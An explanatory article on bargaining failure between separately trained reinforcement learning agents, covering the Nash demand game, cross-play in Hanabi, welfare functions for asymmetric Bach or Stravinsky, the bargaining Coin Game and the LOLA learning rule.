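# Bargaining failure between separately trained reinforcement learning agents

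## What it means for separately trained agents to fail to agree

Bargaining failure between separately trained agents occurs when two AI systems miss a deal that would have benefited both, even though each reliably reaches such deals with the partner it trained with. The problem belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Research on it also draws on the much older economic theory of bargaining.

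Suppose a supplier and a retailer each want software to negotiate contracts for them. Each firm trains its own agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Because a negotiator needs a partner to practise with, each firm trains two agents together, one as the supplier and one as the retailer, and the pair learns to reach a deal nearly every time. The supplier then deploys its supplier agent and the retailer its retailer agent, neither firm having asked how the other trained its agents. When the two agents first meet, they make incompatible demands and the contract falls through. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, take this as their standard case, in which several principals (the people or organisations the agents act for)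 train systems offline and deploy them without coordinating.

### Policies, runs and payoffs

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. A training run is one complete training process with its own random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Each run yields one set of policies, in the example one for each seat. Play between policies from the same run is self-play, and play between policies from different runs is cross-play. Many papers also use "self-play" for a training method in which a learner plays both sides. The two firms had seen only self-play before deployment, but the contract depended on cross-play.

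We can describe what went wrong using terms from game theory. V₁(π₁, π₂) is the total reward player 1 can expect when player 1 follows policy π₁ and player 2 follows π₂, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. V₂ is the same quantity for player 2. The pair (π₁, π₂) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. For player 1, this means that V₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ V₁(π₁′, π₂) for every alternative π₁′. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the players receive if they reach no agreement, and the surplus is what agreement can add to those payoffs.

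A Nash equilibrium is a property of a pair of policies. If π₁ and π₂ are best responses to each other, and so are two policies from another training run, we still can't infer how well a policy from one run will do when paired with a policy from the other.

### The Nash demand game

The Nash demand game is a simple example of how two agents can fail to agree. Two players each name a share of a fixed sum, at the same time and without talking. If the shares add up to no more than the sum, each player receives what it named. Otherwise, both receive nothing.

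Let the sum be 100. The disagreement point is (0, 0) and the surplus is the whole 100. Any two demands that add up to exactly 100 form a Nash equilibrium: a player that asks for more gets nothing, and a player that asks for less gets less. All of these equilibria are Pareto-optimal too, and the players rank them in opposite orders. (There is also a dismal equilibrium in which both players demand everything. Neither can gain by backing down alone, because the other leaves nothing to collect.)

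Suppose the agents in training run A settle on 60 for player 1 and 40 for player 2, while those in run B settle on 40 for player 1 and 60 for player 2. Both runs score 100 in self-play. When player 1 from run A plays player 2 from run B, their demands total 120 and both get nothing. When player 1 from run B plays player 2 from run A, their demands total 80 and 20 goes unclaimed. Cross-play can therefore fail because the demands are too high or too low, although only the first kind of failure looks like a dispute.

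Two people who had never met would probably each ask for 50, and a sensible designer might build that choice into the agents. An even split is an obvious choice here because the players' positions are interchangeable. When they are not, several divisions can each be defended as fair, which makes the failure hard to prevent by design.

### History of the idea

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes the underlying difficulty. When a range of outcomes would be better for both sides than no deal, logic alone does not pick one. At any outcome in the range, at least one side would have been willing to concede more, and the other side knows it. Schelling looked for the answer in commitment, which means visibly giving up one's own ability to concede so that the other side has to.

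His example is the sale of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer's board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets his price, unless the seller has already committed himself to accepting no less than $19,000. In that case no price satisfies both. If the seller would have accepted $16,000 without that commitment, the lost sale costs the two of them at least $4,000 in joint gains.

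Schelling's variation on this story is even closer to the case of trained agents. The parties bargain by letter, and a letter binds its writer when signed but reaches the other party only later. Both may sign before either has read the other's letter, and then there is no sale. A trained policy is rather like such a letter, because its principal fixes it before the meeting and the counterpart cannot read it in advance. The policy can react to what happens in the negotiation, but only in the ways it learned in training.

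The comparison is limited because Schelling's bargainers commit themselves on purpose and can weigh the advantage against the risk of stalemate. He also warned that a bargainer who commits gives up flexibility needlessly unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. A trained agent may become inflexible only because its training partner always settled at the same point. Its principal then faces the risk of stalemate without the bargaining power that a visible commitment would bring.

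Machine learning researchers approached the problem through games in which players have no dispute over how to divide the gains. Training by self-play had already produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, which are two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium policy in such a game guarantees a minimum expected payoff whatever the opponent does. This guarantee disappears once players can gain together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem most simply with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. Agents trained together learn to choose a particular lever and score 1.0, but agents trained separately have no way to know which lever the other will choose, so their expected score is 0.1.

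The same thing happened in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and share information through a limited number of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one leading method and had them play in every combination. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with the others. They had developed private codes during training. For example, one agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. The twelve agents differed in network design as well as random seed, so the drop does not measure the effect of the seed alone, but it shows that agents can score very well in self-play and still fail almost completely with new partners. The paper proposed a training method, Other-Play, as a remedy.

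In the lever game and in Hanabi, both players receive the same reward, so they have no conflict over, for example, which lever to choose. Researchers in Cooperative AI then extended the cross-play test to players with different interests.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma hid the problem

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) roughly describes cooperative AI as a young research field that studies how to build AI systems that help solve cooperation problems between people, between AI agents, or between people and agents. Many of the field's early experiments with learning agents used sequential social dilemmas, which are multi-step games with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

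In one common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The difficulty is the temptation to defect, so researchers looked for learning methods that counter it, for instance by retaliating against defection. The meaning of "cooperation" is clear in this game, so two agents from different runs that have both learned to cooperate have learned much the same thing and have little reason to clash.

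In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues argued that researchers had missed this failure because they chose games with a single cooperative outcome and tested agents only with their training partners. Changing only one of these practices would not have revealed the failure, because agents have nothing to disagree about in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even in cross-play, and agents tested in self-play on a bargaining game have already agreed during training. The draft mentions a 2018 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which deep reinforcement learning agents negotiated over several possible divisions, but that experiment never paired agents from separate runs.

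The draft credits Snidal with making the same complaint about the Prisoner's Dilemma in international relations in 1985, and McAdams with making it in law in 2008. It adds that some social dilemmas do contain several incompatible ways to cooperate, so classifying a game as a social dilemma does not establish whether it can reveal bargaining failure.

The draft opens with Schelling's example of a house sale. It argues that machine learning systems can be implicitly committed to one trade-off between their principals' goals, and that two such commitments can be as incompatible as prices of $16,000 and $19,000 for the same house. It calls games that expose this problem "mixed-motive coordination problems". These games have several equilibria, each best according to some welfare function (a formula that ranks outcomes for the group as a whole), and a policy from one equilibrium does badly against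 a policy from another.

In November 2021 a partly different team published *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. The paper adopted the older name "bargaining problem" for a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. It also introduced the term "normative disagreement" for a cause of bargaining failure, in which agents were trained on incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. This shifted attention from the game to the training, since a bargaining problem that may be ruinous for two firms might have been harmless if they had happened to adopt the same principle.

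### Bargaining failure among multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing, as in Hanabi. Collusion is cooperation that other people have reason not to want, such as price-fixing. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal among agents whose goals only partly overlap, which includes bargaining failure. By this definition, the demand game that ends at (0, 0) is a conflict, and so is the one that leaves 20 unclaimed. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) uses nearly the same definition and calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents.

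The difference between miscoordination and conflict matters in practice because communication resolves miscoordination more easily. If two agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has a reason to lie or deviate. In bargaining, an agent that follows every announcement gives the surplus to whoever speaks first. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems become more capable, but they do not make the same prediction about conflict.

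Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that neither bargaining skill nor obedience to the developer would be enough to ensure agreement. Two highly capable agents could try to agree on a rule for settling their dispute, but any rule will favour one of them, so they would have to bargain over the rule instead. Torges allows that many capable agents might be reasonable enough to reach, through discussion, a rule that both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will select for that kind of reasoning.

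### Private information and incompatible norms

Bargaining can also fail because one side lacks information the other has, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a separate source of failure. Suppose a seller would accept $15,000 for a house and has one chance to name a price. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be $17,000 or $20,000, and only the buyer knows which. Asking just under $17,000 guarantees a sale and earns the seller about $2,000. Asking just under $20,000 earns about $5,000 half the time, or $2,500 on average. A rational seller therefore asks the higher price, and half the time they miss a sale that would have benefited both. If the buyer could prove their limit, the seller could ask just under it without risking the sale.

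Proof of that sort does not resolve disagreements caused by incompatible norms. In the demand game, both players know the amount to be divided, the rules and each other's payoffs, but their demands can still add up to 120, which is more than the amount available. Two agents that know every payoff in a contract can also fail to agree if one was trained to maximise the total gain and the other to divide it as equally as possible.

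Torges draws a similar distinction but includes beliefs as well as facts. His "prior selection problem" arises when agents start with different assumptions about what the other side may be hiding. One agent may regard its own threat as credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Such assumptions can come from training's random starting point or from the partners an agent trained with, so separate training can produce this failure as well as a clash of norms. In both cases, training penalises breakdowns only with the partners present, so an agent learns to get along with partners like those.

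Torges argues that an agent may turn down a poor offer, even if refusal leaves it with nothing, because it may have learned to reject offers below some standard of fairness to protect itself from exploitation. This explanation is needed only where one side makes an offer and the other answers, since in the demand game the players move at the same moment. Human bargaining gives it some support. Torges cites experiments by Henrich and colleagues (2005) with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually lay between 42 and 48 per cent of the sum, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Torges admits that evidence on what happens when people from different cultures play each other is weaker, since distrust of strangers could explain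 the same losses.

A tester can separate the effects of hidden payoffs and incompatible norms by removing one of them. In their November 2021 experiments, Stastny and colleagues gave each player full knowledge of the other's rewards, so hidden payoffs cannot explain any breakdown they found. They concede that this is unrealistic. Principals often have reasons to conceal what they want, and agents in real negotiations would probably have to deal with hidden payoffs and incompatible norms at once.

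## Choosing a game in which agents can disagree about fairness

A cross-play test can reveal a clash of norms only in a game where two agents can follow different rules, each of which a reasonable principal might have chosen, and where they lose something if those rules are incompatible. Many familiar games don't meet these conditions, including some in which the players' interests conflict.

### Four kinds of game

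In a pure coordination problem, such as the lever game, several equilibria are Pareto-optimal and each player is indifferent between them. A smaller example is a game with two actions in which each player gets 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. A mismatch in cross-play shows only that the training runs settled on different conventions.

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) call two policies cooperative if together they maximise the sum of the payoffs, and define a social dilemma as a game in which no cooperative policies form an equilibrium. If one player commits to cooperating unconditionally, the other can profit at its expense. They also assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that player 1's policy from one cooperative pair works with player 2's policy from any other, and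 every such pair divides the total in the same way. Without this assumption, they note, agents would also have to settle how to cooperate and how to split the gains, a problem they leave out of scope. The assumption is reasonable for the games they study, but it rules out bargaining failure.

A bargaining problem is symmetric if, whenever the payoffs (a, b) are attainable, (b, a) is too. The textbook case is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Attending Bach together is worth 3 to player 1 and 2 to player 2. Stravinsky reverses these payoffs, and going to different concerts is worth nothing to either. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI models that take in images as well as text, includes a grid game version called Battle of the Colors. If the red and blue players both stand on the red block,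 red earns 2 and blue earns 1. The blue block reverses these payoffs, and standing on different blocks earns both players nothing.

A bargaining problem is asymmetric if swapping the players changes which payoffs are attainable. Suppose Bach is worth 4 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Player 1 can argue for Bach because it produces more total value, and player 2 can argue for Stravinsky because it gives both players the same amount.

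| Kind of game | Example payoffs | What a failure in cross-play can show |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | (1, 1) for either match, (0, 0) for a mismatch | The runs adopted different conventions |
| Social dilemma | (−1, −1) if both cooperate, (−2, −2) if both defect | An agent gave in to temptation, or punished a partner that had not |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | (3, 2) or (2, 3), (0, 0) for a mismatch | The runs adopted different conventions, or each player held out for its favourite |
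| Asymmetric bargaining problem | (4, 1) or (2, 2), (0, 0) for a mismatch | Either of those, or the agents followed conflicting principles of fairness |

These categories can overlap, because an asymmetric bargaining problem may also tempt players to defect.

### Why a shared coin settles the symmetric case in principle

Suppose both players in the symmetric game can see the same fair coin flip. If they go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither player gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it, since that only produces a mismatch. This is a correlated equilibrium, an equilibrium in which the players' actions depend on a shared signal.

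The coin gives the players equal payoffs without reducing the total. Stastny and colleagues observe that every impartial welfare function, meaning one whose result stays the same if the players trade places, selects it. Two principals with quite different ideas of fairness should therefore both want their agents to use the coin.

Symmetry helps much less without a coin. Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium that treats the players alike, but in this game that equilibrium has each player choose its own favourite with probability 3/5. The players then choose different options 52 per cent of the time and expect only 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get from agreeing on the other's favourite.

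Separately trained agents can fail to coordinate even with a coin. Agents from one training run may learn to play Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, while agents from another learn the reverse. Both score perfectly in self-play, but an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other will make a different choice from its partner on every toss. Taking turns in a repeated game has the same weakness, since two agents that alternate out of step never choose the same option. The coin removes the dispute about fairness, but the agents still need a shared convention, as in a pure coordination game.

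Learning algorithms may also never discover a symmetric solution. Stastny and colleagues used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a training method in which each learner accounts for how its own update will affect the other's learning. They expected unmodified LOLA to fail in the symmetric game too, but chose the asymmetric game for their experiments because reasonable principals could in principle resolve the symmetric one.

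### Four definitions of a good outcome

Economists have proposed several welfare functions for choosing among agreements. Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected payoffs, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs at the disagreement point.

- The utilitarian function is the sum V₁ + V₂.
- The egalitarian function is the smaller of the two gains, V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂. The best outcome is the Pareto-optimal one at which this smaller gain is largest.
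- The Nash function is the product of the gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which each player gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. If b₁ and b₂ are the most each player could get without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff, then (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) = (b₁ − d₁)/(b₂ − d₂). Written as a welfare function, it is the distance between these two ratios, which the players try to minimise.

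### The asymmetric game worked through

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the agreements are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and a mismatch is worth (0, 0), which is also the disagreement point. Suppose the players go to Bach for a share p of the rounds and to Stravinsky for the rest. Their average payoffs are

V₁ = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

V₂ = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

Doubling the second equation and adding it to the first gives V₁ + 2V₂ = 6. The Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, is the part of this line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). The players can reach the points in between by flipping a shared coin or taking turns over many rounds.

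| Welfare function | Calculation | Share of Bach | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4 + p, largest at p = 1 | All | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | 2 − p, largest at p = 0 | None | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², largest at p = 1/2 | Half | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (2 + 2p)/(2 − p) = 4/2, so p = 1/2 | Half | (3, 1.5) |

The Nash product is 4.5 at the even mix and 4 at either end. The players' best attainable payoffs are 4 and 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 twice as much as player 2. A fair coin was neutral in the symmetric game, but here it favours two of these welfare functions over the other two.

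If a utilitarian player 1 always chooses Bach and an egalitarian player 2 always chooses Stravinsky, neither gets anything in any round. The losses are smaller when one agent alternates and the other always makes the same choice, because they match half the time. The average payoffs are then (2, 0.5) if the fixed choice is Bach and (1, 1) if it is Stravinsky.

Neither player ever benefits from a mismatch, so this game is not a social dilemma, and a temptation to defect cannot explain a failure in it. Stastny and colleagues therefore regard the repeated version as a minimal example of an environment where normative disagreement can make bargaining fail.

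Pairing opposed principles is also realistic. Nalebuff (2019), writing about business negotiation, observes that when two perspectives lead to different outcomes, each side will pick the one that favours it. Here player 1's principal does best under the utilitarian function and player 2's under the egalitarian one. The agents would clash in the same way whether or not either side sincerely believed in its principle.

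### Why no welfare function wins the argument

Principals could adopt a single welfare function if one had every desirable property. The table below follows Stastny and colleagues except for the last entry, which needs a qualification. The results for Nash assume players can reach any mixture of two attainable outcomes.

| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
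| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance to affine transformations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resource monotonicity | No | Yes | No | In a restricted form |

Invariance to affine transformations means that adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which agreement is chosen. Suppose player 2's principal multiplies all its rewards by five, as if counting in a smaller currency. Bach is now worth (4, 5) and Stravinsky (2, 10). The sum is highest at Stravinsky and the smaller gain is highest at Bach, so the utilitarian and egalitarian functions have swapped choices even though the concerts haven't changed. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky still give the even mix.

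The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has this invariance. Multiplying a player's payoffs multiplies the largest gain it could get by the same factor, so the fraction of that gain it receives stays the same. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* lists the invariance as a property of both solutions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) mistakenly lists Kalai-Smorodinsky as lacking it.

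Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice. Suppose a new rule limits Stravinsky to half the rounds. The even mix is still available and still maximizes the Nash product. But player 2's best possible payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, which moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about (3.43, 1.29).

Resource monotonicity means that no player should lose when the available payoffs grow. Suppose player 1's payoff from Bach rises from 4 to 6 and everything else stays the same. The Nash solution moves from (3, 1.5) to (5, 1.25), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from the same point to about (4.29, 1.43), so player 2 loses under both. Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantees only that a player cannot lose when the available payoffs grow without changing the other player's best attainable payoff.

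The egalitarian solution stays at (2, 2). This fits *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, in which Samet and Kalai (1985) show that, given some other weak axioms, only egalitarian solutions are monotonic. These solutions depend on comparing one player's payoffs with another's, which many economists doubt is possible.

The Nash function is the only one that satisfies the first four properties together. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence with a form of monotonicity and derives a different unique solution. A principal choosing between the two solutions has to decide which property to give up. Experiments on which welfare functions people prefer are inconclusive, according to the March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues.

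Raising the payoff from 4 to 6 also helps a tester tell which welfare function an agent follows, because the four functions then give four different outcomes. With the original payoffs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions give the same outcome.

### The Coin Game and its bargaining version

Researchers use the Coin Game to study cooperation that takes many steps, rather than a single choice of action as in a matrix game. In the version by Lerer and Peysakhovich, a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A player therefore raises the combined score by 1 when it takes a coin of its own colour and lowers it by 1 when it takes one of the other player's.

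The best joint plan is for each player to collect only coins of its own colour. If both grab every coin as fast as they can, about half the coins go to the wrong player, and each player's gains and losses average to zero. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game is a social dilemma with one obvious way to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues changed the rules to create the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. A Cooperation coin and a Disagreement coin appear at the same time, each either red or blue. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by moving onto it together. Only the player whose colour matches the Disagreement coin can collect it, and that player can do so alone.

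The players' total payoff is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin together, but one player then benefits more than the other. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the player who benefits less should sometimes take a Disagreement coin, and its partner should not retaliate. Players in conflict can block each other by waiting instead of collecting coins, and if they block each other perfectly, both get nothing.

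The bargaining version is therefore both a social dilemma and an asymmetric bargaining problem. When one player takes a Disagreement coin, the other has to work out whether that player is cheating or claiming a fair share. Stastny and colleagues found that some of their agents punished moves that served an impartial welfare function. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains from a mismatch, so there is no cheating to suspect and this confusion cannot arise.

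In the larger game, an agent may also do badly because it never learned to move around the grid properly. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up any of the coins. It makes sense to test agents in the matrix game first, where a low score is easier to interpret, and then see whether the same failure appears on the grid.

### Checks to make before training

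A tester can check whether a game is suitable before training any agents. The first step is to work out which outcome each plausible welfare function selects, since players can have conflicting preferences without disagreeing about fairness. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two equilibria with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher, because it has a lower total, greater inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player.

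This calculation should cover every outcome the agents can reach, including mixtures. If the players in that example can take turns, the egalitarian solution is to play the first equilibrium two-thirds of the time, which gives each of them about 10.33. Some disagreement then returns, but far less than if a reasonable principal could insist on (1, 11).

Different recommendations do harm only if they are incompatible. The March 2021 draft by Stastny and colleagues gives a formal test for this. The test takes two welfare functions, each maximised by some equilibrium, and combines player 1's part of an optimal plan for one with player 2's part of an optimal plan for the other. The game qualifies if no such combination is Pareto-optimal. A game in which player 1 divides a sum and player 2 has no say would fail the test, because player 1's choice would always take effect and nothing would be wasted,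 even if the principals disagreed about the right division.

Computing the optimal plans may be impractical in a large game, but researchers can sometimes construct the competing equilibria by hand. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) does this for a variant of the board game Diplomacy that rewards players for demilitarising. On a simplified board, two players border the same neutral province. In one efficient equilibrium, the first player leaves the province to the second, and in another, the second leaves it to the first. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. This proves that the simplified game is a bargaining problem, but it does not show that different principles of fairness favour different equilibria.

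The rules for making offers can also remove the disagreement. Garrido-Merchán analyses a game in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each rejection multiplies what is left by a factor δ below 1. If both players plan rationally at every stage, the only equilibrium gives the first proposer 1/(1 + δ) of the sum, which is two-thirds if δ is 0.5 and about 50.25 per cent if δ is 0.99. The rules do not select a division in this way in simultaneous-move games like those of Stastny and colleagues.

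Designers must also specify the disagreement payoff, which they usually leave implicit, as Garrido-Merchán notes. Every welfare function here except the utilitarian one depends on it. Suppose a mismatch in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky were worth 1 to player 1 and still 0 to player 2. The Nash solution would move from (3, 1.5) to (3.5, 1.25), and the egalitarian one from (2, 2) to about (2.67, 1.67), even though the available agreements would be unchanged.

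The utilitarian function has the opposite problem, since it may favour an agreement that one player would be better off refusing. In a grid game from *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012), two players start from unequal positions and try to reach their goals. One outcome gives players 1 and 2 about 32.1 and 42.1, and another gives them 85 and −10. The second has a slightly higher total, but player 2 would do better with the disagreement payoff of 0, which each player gets when both plan for the worst. A tester using the utilitarian function should therefore exclude outcomes that leave either player below its disagreement payoff.

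Finally, the tester should check whether one player can compensate the other. Suppose the players in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky value money equally and can pay each other any amount. They can then go to Bach, which produces a total of 5, and divide that total as they like. The frontier becomes V₁ + V₂ = 5, which is symmetric. The egalitarian, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions all give each player 2.5, and the utilitarian function ranks every division equally. Agents could still make incompatible demands, as in the demand game, but no longer because these four welfare functions conflict.

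The tester can keep the dispute about fairness by forbidding payments or by having the players value them differently. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two players divide one unit. Player 1 values its share x at x, and player 2 values its share y at √y. The Nash solution gives player 1 two-thirds of the unit, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 0.618.

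## Training the agents separately, and why their agreements differ

Two runs of the same program, on the same game and with the same rewards, can settle on incompatible agreements even without a bug or a hostile designer. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is a small enough game to show how with a little arithmetic.

### How a run settles on one agreement

Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses Bach, and q the probability that player 2 does. Their expected payoffs in a single round are

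V₁ = 4pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

V₂ = pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q)

A simple learner adjusts its probability of choosing Bach in whichever direction raises its own payoff against the other player's current behaviour, and it adjusts more when the payoff rises more steeply. The slope of player 1's payoff is 6q − 2, so player 1 shifts towards Bach whenever player 2 chooses Bach more than a third of the time. Player 2's slope is 3p − 2, so player 2 shifts towards Bach only when player 1 chooses Bach more than two-thirds of the time.

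The random seed determines where p and q start. Suppose run A starts with both at 0.5. Player 1's slope is 1 and player 2's is −0.5, so player 1 moves towards Bach twice as fast as player 2 moves towards Stravinsky. Player 2's probability of choosing Bach is still about 0.45 when player 1's passes two-thirds, and from then on both move towards Bach until they always choose it.

Run B starts with p at 0.3 and q at 0.4. Player 2 now moves towards Stravinsky much faster than player 1 moves towards Bach. Player 2's probability of choosing Bach soon falls below a third, so player 1 starts moving towards Stravinsky too, and both end up always choosing it.

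Learning then stops, because neither player can gain by changing alone. Player 2 in run A would lose its payoff of 1 by switching, and player 1 in run B would lose its payoff of 2. If every starting point is equally likely, about 55 per cent of runs end at Bach and 45 per cent at Stravinsky. Two independent runs therefore reach different agreements about half the time, and when they do, a pair made up of one player from each run earns nothing.

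Real learners also try random actions during training, so a few lucky early matches can have the same effect as a favourable start. In either case, the training objective does not show which convention self-play picked, as Garrido-Merchán observes of games with interchangeable conventions. The objective also does not measure how well a policy would do with an agent it has not trained with. Hu and colleagues show this with a version of the lever game in which nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Two agents that have not trained together would average about 0.11 each if they chose at random among the nine. They would get 0.9 each by choosing the tenth, which both can single out because its reward is unique. Self-play never settles on that lever, since partners that train together can get 1 by agreeing on any of the others.

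Training can favour one equilibrium over the other. Garrido-Merchán reports that independent learners that explore tend, under a wide range of conditions, to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the products are tied, at 4 × 1 for Bach and 2 × 2 for Stravinsky. Raising player 1's payoff from Bach to 6 makes them 6 and 4, and the simple learners above then end at Bach in about 65 per cent of runs. A change that helps a tester tell welfare functions apart can therefore hide some of the bargaining failure by making the runs more alike.

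The amount of exploration also affects where learning ends. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found that in some games with several equilibria, the end point can change drastically at critical exploration rates. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) examines what happens when agents explore more for a while and then stop. In some games, they always end at the risk-dominant equilibrium. In others, the result depends on how much each agent explores and whether they explore at the same time, so the agents can't know in advance where they will end up.

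### Arbitrary conventions and rival principles

Separately trained agents can differ because chance led their runs to different conventions, or because their principals gave them different objectives.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example of a difference that arises by chance. Robots that learn by self-play to avoid each other will swerve left in some runs and right in others, so robots from independent runs crash half the time when paired. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. Formally, it treats each convention as a set of policies and calls two policies compatible if they earn a high joint return. The sets can overlap because an adaptive policy may be able to follow several conventions, much as a bilingual speaker can talk to two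 people who share no language with each other.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when the agents are trained on different objectives. If one principal trains its agent to maximize the total payoff and the other trains its agent to minimize inequality, every run may produce exactly the agent its principal wanted, and retraining with new seeds won't help.

Run A above ended at the utilitarian outcome and run B at the egalitarian one, although neither was trained on a welfare function. The difference came from the random seed, but a tester who sees only the finished agents could easily mistake it for a disagreement about fairness.

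Separate training doesn't always lead to incompatible conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers trained from five seeds in all 25 pairings. Their success rate and realism in cross-play closely matched those in self-play. The test covered only saved versions with the best trade-offs between success and realism, which may have screened out the odder conventions.

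### Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness

For their 2021 experiments, Stastny and colleagues wanted one algorithm with no explicit welfare function and one that takes a welfare function as an input. For the first, they used LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) designed it to correct simple learners' treatment of the other player as a fixed part of the environment.

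Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, the numbers that training adjusts. A simple learner changes its parameters by

δ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which player 1's own parameters raise its payoff fastest, and δ is the size of the step. LOLA instead aims for a high payoff after player 2 has taken its own next learning step, which it takes to be Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. For a small step, that payoff is approximately

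V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as fixed. The change in player 1's parameters becomes

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the simple learner's step. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in player 2's policy affect player 1's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in player 1's policy alter the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that lead player 2 to learn behaviour that benefits player 1. Player 1 assumes that player 2 learns with step size η.

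This is useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma because a player that retaliates gives the other a reason to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81.0 per cent of the time, against 20.8 per cent for simple learners. LOLA agents received an average reward of −1.06 per round and simple learners −1.98, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2.

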